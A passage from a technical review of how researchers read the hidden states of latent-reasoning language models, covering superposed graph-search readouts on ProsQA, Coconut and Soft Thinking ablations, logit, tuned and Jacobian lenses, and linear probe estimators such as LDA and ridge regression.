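| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.10σ² | 1.05σ |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.56σ² | 1.25σ |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.3σ² | 3.20σ |

Solving jointly does not change which of two candidates ranks higher if their embeddings are equally long. The estimated weights differ by $(s_1 - s_2)/(1-\rho)$, which always has the same sign as $s_1 - s_2$.

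With three candidates, the simple readout can pick a node that isn't in the state. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are perpendicular, and node 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each. A state that holds nodes 1 and 2 with weight 1 has inner products of 1, 1 and 1.2, so the readout picks node 3, which is absent. Solving for all three weights gives the correct values of 1, 1 and 0, but raises the noise variance for node 3 to 3.6σ². The simple readout is especially likely to make this error when a state holds several answers at once, because an absent node's similarities to those answers add up in its inner product.

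Joint estimation adds little noise when the list of candidates is short. For N random embeddings in d dimensions, it multiplies the noise variance by roughly 1/(1 − N/d). With 768 dimensions, this factor is 1.03 for 23 candidates and about 11 for 700. If there are more candidates than dimensions, the equations have no unique solution, and the researcher must assume that few candidates are present, as sparse optimisation does. Joint estimation removes interference only between candidates on the list, so a node that the researcher leaves out can still distort the estimates for the others.

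### What trained models' states contain

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems from ProsQA, a set of artificial reasoning questions that amount to graph search, to see whether it would learn the same method. The graphs have about 23 nodes and 36 edges on average, and the solutions take three or four steps. They trained the model in stages, following the Coconut method. At stage i, the model learned to predict the i-th node of a correct path after i latent thoughts.

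The model answered almost every test question correctly, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning scored about 75 per cent, no better than one that answered directly. A 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning scored 83 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each thought with every node's embedding to see what the thoughts contained. The table gives averages over three training runs. Frontier nodes are exactly as many steps from the root as the model has taken, and optimal nodes are the frontier nodes on the way to the answer. Each group except the unreachable nodes includes the groups below it in the table.

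| Node group | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable so far | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

These vectors do not have length 1, so their inner products are comparable with one another but not with the 0.33 and 0.10 calculated above. The values for nodes the search has not reached stay near zero, as the construction predicts, but the reachable nodes do not have equal weights. By step 4 the optimal nodes average 9.35, while all reachable nodes average 0.60, so the nodes from earlier steps must have faded almost completely. The trained thought is closer to a weighted list of the current frontier than to a record of everything reached. Picking the largest inner product would usually find the right path, but a threshold meant to recover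 the whole reachable set would miss many nodes.

The attention weights show the same pattern. At step 1, edges that leave a reachable node received an average score of 2.12, summed over the eight attention heads, compared with 0.04 for other edges. At step 4, these two averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path received 2.23.

Since training always showed the model a correct path, the preference for optimal nodes might come from the labels. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training another model to predict a random frontier node at each stage. It was also nearly perfect on the test questions, and its thoughts had a similar pattern of inner products, including the preference for optimal nodes. The labels at the intermediate stages therefore can't fully explain the preference, and Zhu and colleagues did not settle what else causes it. All these models were small and learned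 only this task, and researchers dispute whether fine-tuned language models search in the same way.

### Why some nodes weigh more than others

The same team studied how training sets the weights. In a simplified model, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, showed that a node's new weight is its old weight plus a share from every node that points to it:

$$\lambda_v^{\text{new}} = \lambda_v + \mu\sum_{u\to v}\lambda_u$$

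The number μ measures how strongly the model follows edges. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of 0.58, B points to D and G, and C points to G. With μ = 1, the new weights of D and G are 0.58 and 1.15, and a softmax over the weights makes G 1.8 times as probable as D. With μ = 10, the weights are 5.8 and 11.5, and G is about 320 times as probable. A large μ thus concentrates probability on nodes with many incoming edges, whether or not they lead to the answer.

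Training on correct paths usually prevents this. The gradient of μ is proportional to the difference between the number of edges from nodes already reached into the correct next node and the average number of such edges into the nodes the model predicts. When the model begins to favour nodes with more of these edges than the correct one has, the gradient pushes μ back down. μ therefore settles at a finite value unless the correct node has the most of these edges. With μ finite, several nodes keep comparable weights even though each training example shows only one path.

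In the standard model, the gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges levelled off at around 60. The gap kept growing in a model whose training loss rewarded any frontier node. That model still answered 99.0 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 96.2 per cent for the standard model, so a bounded μ isn't necessary for good answers on this task. The derivation's assumptions include perpendicular embeddings, linear attention and a first layer that already copies the edges.

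Zhu and colleagues also derived the scores at the answer marker:

$$\text{score}_v = \mu_A\,\lambda_v + \mu_R\,[v \text{ is a candidate}]$$

The bracket is 1 for the two candidates and 0 for other nodes. If candidate D has a weight of 0.1 and non-candidate G has a weight of 0.8, D scores higher than G only if $\mu_R$ is more than 0.7 times $\mu_A$. Comparing only the two candidates also prevents heavily weighted non-candidates from being chosen.

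### How much width matters

The ratio √(d/K) suggests a wider state should help and extra layers should not. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by training models with about 15 million parameters each on ProsQA. A model with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0 per cent accuracy, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4 per cent. No model with 64 dimensions or fewer exceeded 68.3 per cent at any depth.

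In *Emergence of Superposition*, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 62.0 per cent when its width was cut from 768 to 384. Interference between nodes probably explains only part of this fall. At d = 384 the noise is about 0.05, and even if the state held all 23 nodes of an average graph with equal weights, the signal would be 0.21. A comparison of two candidates would then fail about twice in a thousand cases. The narrow model must also fit the source and target of each edge into the same space. Poor training settings may contribute too. A lower learning rate reduced the wider model's accuracy to 62.1 per cent, and doubling the length of the first training stage brought it back to 97.0.

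### Which embedding matrix to use

Some models, including GPT-2, tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, using the same weights for both. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rely on GPT-2's tied matrices to justify reading latent thoughts by their similarity to tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma models and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters also tie their matrices, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep them separate.

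In an untied model, the input and output embedding matrices can be very different. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the average to only 0.574.

The appropriate matrix depends on where the state comes from:

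- For a state from the last layer, use the unembedding matrix, because the model itself scores that state against it.
- For a vector that enters the first layer, such as a Soft Thinking mixture, use the input embeddings that went into it.
- A Coconut thought is both the output of the last layer and the next input. In an untied model, the unembedding matrix shows which token the model would have written, while the input matrix shows which token the thought resembles as an input. The two can disagree.

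Tying the input and output matrices does not affect whether a model can learn the search. The tied and untied models in *Emergence of Superposition* both scored 98.8 per cent. However, Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied matrix resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix, with cosine similarities of 0.719 and 0.525 after linear alignment. They attribute this to the output side sending much stronger gradients to the shared matrix early in training.

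An inner product also depends on the length of the candidate's embedding. At a given angle to the state, an embedding twice as long gives an inner product twice as large. Lopardo and colleagues found that the length of output vectors varies with how common the token is, so inner products can be higher for some tokens for reasons unrelated to the state. The inner product is still the right choice for predicting what the model would write, since the model uses it too. For judging which candidate's direction the state most resembles, it is better to divide the inner product by the embedding's length.

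### Middle layers and the logit lens

The logit lens extends the comparison to earlier layers. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer, applies the model's final normalisation, and scores every token with the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

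The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. Suppose a middle layer represents a node as (0, 1) and later layers rotate this to (1, 0), the node's row in the unembedding matrix. The logit lens gives the node a score of 0 at the middle layer, even though the state contains the node.

Readings from early layers are the least reliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the predictions from these layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens is biased toward some tokens until the end of the network. A high score for a frequent token in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the state contains it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such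 as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens corrects for the change of directions by fitting a linear map and a constant for each layer, so that the layer's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. This requires text but no labels for the target, though it can't make every layer readable. Lopardo and colleagues found that the tuned lens's predictions at the input of a tied OLMo-1B model still differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied version. Sharing a matrix with the output evidently does not make early states easier to read.

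In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in a function's input changes its output. Here the input is the middle-layer state, and the output is the final-layer states at the same and later positions. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts and multiplies the state by the average, J, before scoring tokens. The readout direction for a token with unembedding vector w is therefore $J^{\top}w$ instead of w, and the logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix. *U-Space* (2026) reports that ten prompts are enough for the lens to outperform the established alternatives, and that it works best after the first third of the network and before the final layers.

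Gurnee and colleagues also read these directions jointly by approximating each state as a sum of a few token directions with positive weights. This approximation limits the false readings that overlapping directions cause.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any particular prompt. They show that the lens favours directions whose effects on the output are large, steady from one token position to the next, and similar across contexts. The topic of a document fits that description, but the lens may miss a feature whose effect reverses when the prompt includes "today is opposite day". They also prove that the directions the lens selects can account for almost none of the variation in the hidden states, in which case keeping only the dominant components would remove them.

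### Names of several tokens

All these methods give one score per token, but many node names consist of several tokens. The original ProsQA questions, for example, use invented words such as "blicket", which an ordinary tokenizer may split. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each node its own token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the tokenizer splits the node names "blicket" and "blorple" into "bl" + "icket" and "bl" + "orple". The last layer predicts one token at a time, so a state that is about to produce either name may score highly only for "bl", and comparing first tokens can't distinguish the two nodes.

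Averaging the embeddings of each name's pieces gives every node its own vector. If the pieces are perpendicular and equally long, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share one piece. Solving for both weights would remove the resulting bias but raise the noise variance by a third. However, the model may not represent a name as the average of its pieces. If it uses another direction for "blicket", comparing states with token embeddings won't reliably find that direction, and the researcher needs labelled examples to estimate it.

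## Checking whether a reasoning state holds several candidates

A readout with weight on several nodes does not by itself show that the model is searching several paths. Suppose a graph has edges A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the answer is D, and the first latent thought has a weight of 0.6 on B and 0.4 on C. This could have three explanations:

- In a parallel search, the model follows both branches, so the next thought contains D and E.
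- Under plain uncertainty, the model follows one branch but has not yet settled on which. Language models spread probability over several tokens in this way before most words they write.
- With a shortcut, the model has already worked out D from the prompt, and the weights on B and C do not affect its answer.

Four tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | Parallel search | Uncertainty | Shortcut |
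|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with written reasoning | Weights more spread out | Weights about equally spread out | Answer appears earlier |
| Follow the weights step by step | D and E both appear at step 2 | Only one branch continues | D leads from the start |
| Replace the mixture with its top token | E disappears from the next state | Little changes | Little changes |
| Remove the latent thoughts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy hardly changes |

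Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Soft Thinking, to pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and to small models trained from scratch.

### Soft Thinking

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, solve 500 mathematics problems once with Soft Thinking and once with ordinary written reasoning. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five layers and calculated the entropy of the resulting token probabilities. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The two methods had almost the same entropy at every layer, high in the early and middle layers and near zero at the end of the network.

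Separate runs can diverge in their reasoning, so the researchers changed only one input in a second test. They replaced one mixture with the embedding of its most probable token and kept all earlier inputs the same. The new hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals.

Much of that similarity arises because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as two tokens with weights of 0.96 and 0.04. Replacing such a mixture with its top token would change little in any model. When the output probabilities were more even, the leading tokens were usually prepositions or punctuation marks rather than competing reasoning steps.

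Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weights. By the middle layers, the states were again close to those from the top token alone. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0 per cent of the problems, fewer than with written reasoning (97.1 per cent) or normal Soft Thinking (about 96.7 per cent).

The researchers attribute this collapse to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting one next token. They fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Entropy at the final layer started near its maximum and fell gradually during training, while a copy with random weights had high entropy at every layer. However, an untrained network's next-token predictions have high entropy after any input, mixed or not. A trained network's predictions could also have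 low entropy while its middle layers still carry the mixture. The replacement test is better evidence of collapse because it compares the hidden states directly.

### Fine-tuned Coconut

To test Coconut, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models of different sizes on ProsQA. They then removed the latent thoughts and checked which of the two named candidates each model assigned the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0 per cent with or without the latent thoughts. The largest drop was 1.0 percentage point, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent, in the smallest SmolLM2 model.

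The weights over successive steps suggest that Coconut took a shortcut by finding the answer while reading the question and carrying it through the latent thoughts. On five-step problems, the final answer was the most probable of the graph's nodes from step 0 onwards. In a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node was the most probable at the early steps, and the final answer became the most probable only at the last step.

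On 17 of 500 test questions, however, the model was right with its thoughts and wrong without them. The answer had only about 25 to 35 per cent of the probability on these questions, so the thoughts may matter when the prompt alone does not determine the answer.

Two other groups found the same thing on this task. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.0 per cent accuracy with thoughts and 97.8 per cent without. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored only 2.4 per cent, so the scoring did not restrict the model to the two candidates. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six thoughts. The models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answer, whereas models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps on the datasets tested.

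GPT-2 trained to answer ProsQA questions directly reached 76.0 per cent in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, compared with 98.0 for Coconut. But Coconut's training included written solutions, which the direct model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, write out their reasoning or use latent thoughts. With the same training data, Coconut's direct and latent modes were equally accurate on ProsQA. Coconut's 22-point advantage therefore seems to come from what it learned in training, not from the latent thoughts it computes when answering.

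### When thoughts are needed

The result is different for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on each task with Coconut and with a control. The control kept Coconut's training stages, but instead of feeding hidden states back into the model, it gave each thought position a learned "pause" vector that was the same for every question.

| Model | Graph task, with → without thoughts | Arithmetic, with → without thoughts |
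|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Pause vectors | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

Coconut clearly needs its thoughts for arithmetic, but they seem to hold one solution in compressed form rather than several rival solutions. Aswal and colleagues found that a single thought seldom decoded to two or more of the solution's intermediate results. In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The leading tokens of successive thoughts include 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps, they could find a complete valid solution in the thoughts of the Coconut version of GPT-2 for 93 per cent of correct answers. Solutions to other problems turned up in at most 8 per cent of cases across the models tested.

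The pause control also weakens an earlier argument for parallel search. The original Coconut study stopped the model after some number of thoughts, made it continue in words, and measured the probability it gave each node at that depth. The probability was spread across nodes and gradually concentrated on the right branch. This looked like breadth-first search, which explores all nodes at one distance before moving further out. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern with pause vectors, and it reversed when they kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training stages. Those stages teach the model to write the remaining steps after a given number of thoughts, so the measurement largely reflects what the model was taught to do. The Coconut and pause models might both still hold several candidates, but the pattern is not evidence that feeding thoughts back produces them.

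A model may use its thoughts even if its answer survives their removal, because it may have a second route to that answer. Aswal and colleagues tested this by giving the model a different question's prompt and restoring the original states only at the thought positions. On the graph task, this recovered almost nothing of the original answer, while on arithmetic it recovered more than any other restoration in Coconut. Amplifying certain directions in the thoughts by up to 100 times did change graph answers, but it takes the states far outside their normal range. The thoughts can therefore influence the output on the graph task, but they probably contribute little in ordinary use.

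### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, using the method of the reachability study. In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the most weight at intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. The answer did not dominate until late. Without the thoughts, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

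The fall in accuracy shows that the model depends on its thoughts. But 13.8 per cent is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the score cannot be used to measure how much the thoughts contribute. The model must either choose the wrong candidate most of the time or, more plausibly, name some other node. It was trained to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts, so with no thoughts it may name an early node instead of a candidate.

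A fairer baseline is a model of the same size trained to answer directly, which scored about 75 per cent in the reachability study. Latent thoughts add about 20 points over that baseline. The other 60 or so points of the drop come from running a model in a way it wasn't trained for. Scoring only the two candidates, as was done for the fine-tuned models, would separate lost information from disrupted output. The current drops of 1.0 and 80.7 points are not on the same scale.

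The figure also varies a lot between training runs. The table compares the main results, from one run at each depth, with averages and standard deviations over three runs. All models have 768 dimensions.

| Layers | Main result, with / without thoughts | Three runs, with thoughts | Three runs, without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 |
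| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 |

The two-layer model depends heavily on its thoughts in every run, though removing them lowers its score by an average of 65 points rather than 81. One of the four-layer runs still scored 61.8 per cent without thoughts. The average drop is only 15 points at eight layers and 17 points, with a standard deviation of 27, at 12 layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude in their main text that extra depth does not lead to shortcuts, but the three-run averages suggest that it often does. Their step-by-step readouts are consistent with the averages, because the answer appears early in the deeper models, as it does in fine-tuned GPT-2.

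The researchers also removed the thoughts from the models with about 15 million parameters described earlier, in which extra depth comes at the cost of width:

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 ± 4.9 | 39.7 ± 20.8 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 ± 4.3 | 73.2 ± 1.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 ± 7.1 | 70.0 ± 6.3 |

The two deepest models score about as well as a model that answers directly, and they barely use their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute this to the models being narrow. Width does matter when depth is fixed, since narrowing a two-layer model from 768 to 128 dimensions lowered its accuracy from 96.7 to 67.1 per cent, and the drop in accuracy from removing thoughts shrank from 64.7 to 6.5 points. But the previous table shows that adding layers at a constant 768 dimensions also lowers accuracy and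 reliance on thoughts, so width cannot be the whole explanation.

Even for the two-layer model, parallel search is less certain than dependence on thoughts. A model that learns to predict one next node should spread its probability over the neighbours if it can't yet tell which one leads to the answer. The readout groups nodes into the correct next node, the wrong neighbours, the answer and everything else, so it doesn't show whether the wrong neighbours' successors appear at the following step. That would distinguish search from uncertainty about the next node.

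### Measures of compression and parallelism

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Latent-SFT, the method that provides the main evidence for several candidates in a fine-tuned language model. Like Soft Thinking, Latent-SFT builds each thought as a weighted average of token embeddings, but it trains the model to produce useful weights. An encoder summarises every r tokens of a written solution as one distribution over the vocabulary, and the model learns to generate these distributions. With r = 2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8 per cent on four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 53.8 per cent for written reasoning, and its chains were 5.5 times shorter.

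To find out what the thoughts contain, Deng and colleagues first measured compression. They matched each thought t with the r written tokens it replaces, $S_t$, and counted how many of these were among the thought's K most probable tokens:

$$\text{ECR@}K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|S_t\cap \text{Top}_K(p_t)\right|$$

Here $p_t$ is the thought's distribution and T is the number of thoughts. If the first of two thoughts contains both of its tokens and the second contains one, the score is 1.5. Nearly every problem scored above 1, so a typical thought covers more than one written token. But some matches may be due to chance, because arithmetic solutions reuse a small set of numbers and symbols and K was as high as 300. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with a score for unrelated solutions, like the baseline that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used.

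The second measure concerns parallel paths. GPT-5 wrote alternative solutions to each problem. For solution m, $\text{mass}_{m,t}$ is the probability that thought t gives to that solution's tokens at the corresponding point, counting only the thought's top 100 tokens. Deng and colleagues average the logarithms over thoughts, turn the averages into shares with a softmax, and convert the entropy of the shares into an effective number of paths:

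$$\text{score}_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \text{mass}_{m,t}, \qquad P_m = \frac{e^{\text{score}_m}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_m P_m\log P_m\Big)$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2 when two solutions share the support equally and 1 when one solution has all of it. Deng and colleagues count anything above 1.7 as parallel reasoning. They equate this threshold with a 70–30 split, but that split gives 1.84, and 1.7 is closer to a 78–22 split. Most problems exceeded the threshold, with an average of three to four paths, and the second-best path typically had more than 0.6 times the share of the best.

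High values can arise without any parallel reasoning, for two reasons:

- Alternative solutions share tokens. If every thought puts 0.9 of its probability on a number that four solutions all use at that point, the four get equal scores and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4. A larger r matches more tokens to each thought and so creates more chances for overlap, which may be why parallelism rose with compression.
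- The score averages over thoughts instead of adding up their evidence. Suppose all six thoughts give solution 1 a mass of 0.8 and solution 2 a mass of 0.2. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.65. Adding the logarithms would favour solution 1 by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 1.

$N_{\text{eff}}$ therefore shows that the thoughts are compatible with several solutions, which could also be true of a model that is merely unsure how to proceed. The higher accuracy does not settle the question either, because it may come from better generalisation. Latent-SFT adds random noise to its training targets to prevent overfitting, and without that noise the average accuracy fell to 53.2 per cent, slightly below that of written reasoning. Deng and colleagues did not remove one path from a thought to see whether the model stopped pursuing it.

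### Replacing thoughts instead of removing them

Removal changes both the length and content of the input. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) separated these effects in a chess model based on Qwen3-14B, which produces four latent thoughts before explaining and choosing a move. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves.

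| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the model's thoughts with an average thought or random vectors did not measurably harm its play, so the model was not using board-specific information from them. The thoughts contained little such information, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between different boards. But filling the same positions with zeros ruined the model's play, even though zeros carry no less information about the board than random vectors. The model had never received such an input. Unfamiliar input alone can therefore cause a steep drop in performance after an intervention, and it may also explain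 the 13.8 per cent. Putting an average thought into the from-scratch graph models would test this.

The chess result comes from one training run, which produced a weak player. The model matched the best move of Stockfish, a chess engine, 9 to 10 per cent of the time, about as often as a random legal move would. The model may not have searched successfully, in which case there would be no successful search to find in its thoughts.

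Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between questions instead. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent when it was given the written reasoning for another question, but only moved from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent when it was given another question's latent thoughts. The latent swap still changed 17.9 per cent of the answers, so the thoughts had some influence. But the models learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so the test doesn't show how they would use latent thoughts if they were trained on exam questions.

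The same study trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on questions whose context included an extra passage hinting at the answer. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the test passage hinted at the right answer, 13 per cent without a passage, and almost zero when it hinted at a wrong answer. Reliance on the hint rose sharply in the second epoch, when latent thoughts first replaced written steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the latent thoughts, but by then the model had also trained on the misleading data for longer, and they report no comparison model that kept writing out its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that models can still learn shortcuts when they use latent reasoning, but it doesn't establish that latent reasoning is the cause.

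### Sources of the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training. On graph search, small models trained from scratch need their latent thoughts, while fine-tuned language models do not. Only the fine-tuned models were pretrained, but the from-scratch models also had a simpler vocabulary and learned to predict one node at a time, whereas the fine-tuned models learned to write out all the remaining steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small model first on written solutions and then on latent thoughts. Its weights still spread over neighbouring nodes, so learning to write out this task does not by itself cause the collapse. Their experiments do not separate the effects of large-scale pretraining, vocabulary and training target.

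Researchers also disagree about what counts as superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues require a state to encode a distribution over several possible continuations, which plain uncertainty also satisfies. Deng and colleagues require support for several complete solutions. Aswal and colleagues require wrong candidates to compete with the right one. The reachability construction is stricter still, requiring every candidate in the state to produce its own successors. The three to four paths in Latent-SFT are therefore compatible with the single intermediate results in Coconut's arithmetic. The paths are alternative solutions that share tokens, while the intermediate results are separate results from one solution, and the two findings come from different models.

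The claim that a model "uses" a thought is similarly ambiguous. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics. In both Switch and the chess model, replacing a thought with zeros did the most damage, followed by skipping it and then by replacing it with a random vector. Switch's developers concluded that the latent step does useful computation, while Kshirsagar concluded from the chess model that the content of the thoughts does not matter. They define "use" differently, but their results also differ, since random vectors lowered Switch's score by 9.5 points and did not lower the chess model's. However, Switch was tested only on problems it had already solved, so random changes to its answers could only lower its score.

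To test for the strictest definition directly, a researcher could subtract C from the first thought in the opening example and leave B in place. If the model is searching both branches, E should disappear from the next thought while D remains.

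## Fitting a probe direction from labelled examples

Some targets, such as "born in 1950", "this answer is false" or "the writer is annoyed", have no corresponding row in the embedding matrix, so the researcher has to estimate their readout directions from labelled examples. The standard estimators differ mainly in how they treat variation unrelated to the target.

### The estimators and their assumptions

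For a yes-or-no target, let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average hidden states of the positive and negative examples. Difference of means uses the vector from one average to the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies that vector by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the classes, which describes how the coordinates vary, separately and together, among examples with the same label:

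$$v_{\text{means}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad v_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Difference of means is the best linear readout if the states in each class vary equally in every direction. LDA assumes only that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, which makes the log-odds that an example is positive a linear function of its hidden state h.

The price is that Σ has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and inverting it magnifies errors in the estimate. Shrinkage limits the damage by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix:

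$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\sigma^2 I$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance across coordinates and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LDA, and setting α = 1 gives the difference of means. The Ledoit–Wolf formula sets α from the estimated sampling noise.

Logistic regression keeps the linear log-odds but drops the Gaussian assumption. It models the probability of a positive label as

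$$P(y=1\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h+b)}}$$

and chooses the v and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on the squared length of v. Without the penalty, the weights grow without limit whenever some linear readout separates the training examples perfectly.

For a numerical target, least squares minimises the total squared error. It assumes that the target is a linear function of the state plus noise of constant variance. Ridge regression makes the same assumption but adds a penalty of strength λ, which favours small weights:

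$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v\cdot h_j+b-y_j)^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

These methods are more closely related than they look. If the researcher codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, ridge regression returns a multiple of

$$\left(\Sigma+\tfrac{\lambda}{n}I\right)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

With λ = 0, this is LDA's direction. As λ grows, it turns towards the difference of means.

### A loud direction unrelated to the target

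Call a direction loud if the states vary a lot along it and quiet if they vary little. Suppose a positive label adds (1, 0) to the state, while the topic of the text adds t times (0.6, 0.8). The topic is unrelated to the label, t has a standard deviation of 3, and each coordinate also has noise with a deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data and Gaussian t and noise, the estimators give:

| Estimator | Direction | AUROC |
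|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.65 |
| Ridge with λ/n = 9 | (1, −0.29) | 0.72 |
| LDA or least squares | (1, −0.72) | 0.87 |

Difference of means finds the label's direction, but reading along it also picks up 0.6t from the topic. LDA comes close to (1, −0.75), the direction that cancels the topic exactly. With a weak penalty, logistic regression approaches LDA's direction in this example. A strong penalty leaves more of the topic in the readout, as it does for ridge.

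If the topic's direction were perpendicular to the label's, every estimator would give the topic zero weight on average, but in a finite sample the two classes differ in their average topic by chance. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the typical difference in t is 3 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.6, more than half the size of the label's effect. Difference of means includes this error in its direction, whereas LDA and least squares reduce it because they divide by the variance, which is high along the topic's direction. In low-variance directions, dividing by the variance amplifies the error instead.

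### The weight on one principal component

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what least squares and ridge do with each principal component. Let $z_j$ be the position of example j along one component, with the averages of z and y subtracted. Positions along different components are uncorrelated in the sample, so the total squared error splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight w on one component minimises

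$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j-y_j)^2+\lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives $w\left(\sum z_j^2+\lambda\right)=\sum z_j y_j$. Dividing both sums by n turns them into a variance and a covariance:

$$w=\frac{\text{cov}(z,y)}{\sigma_z^2+\lambda/n}$$

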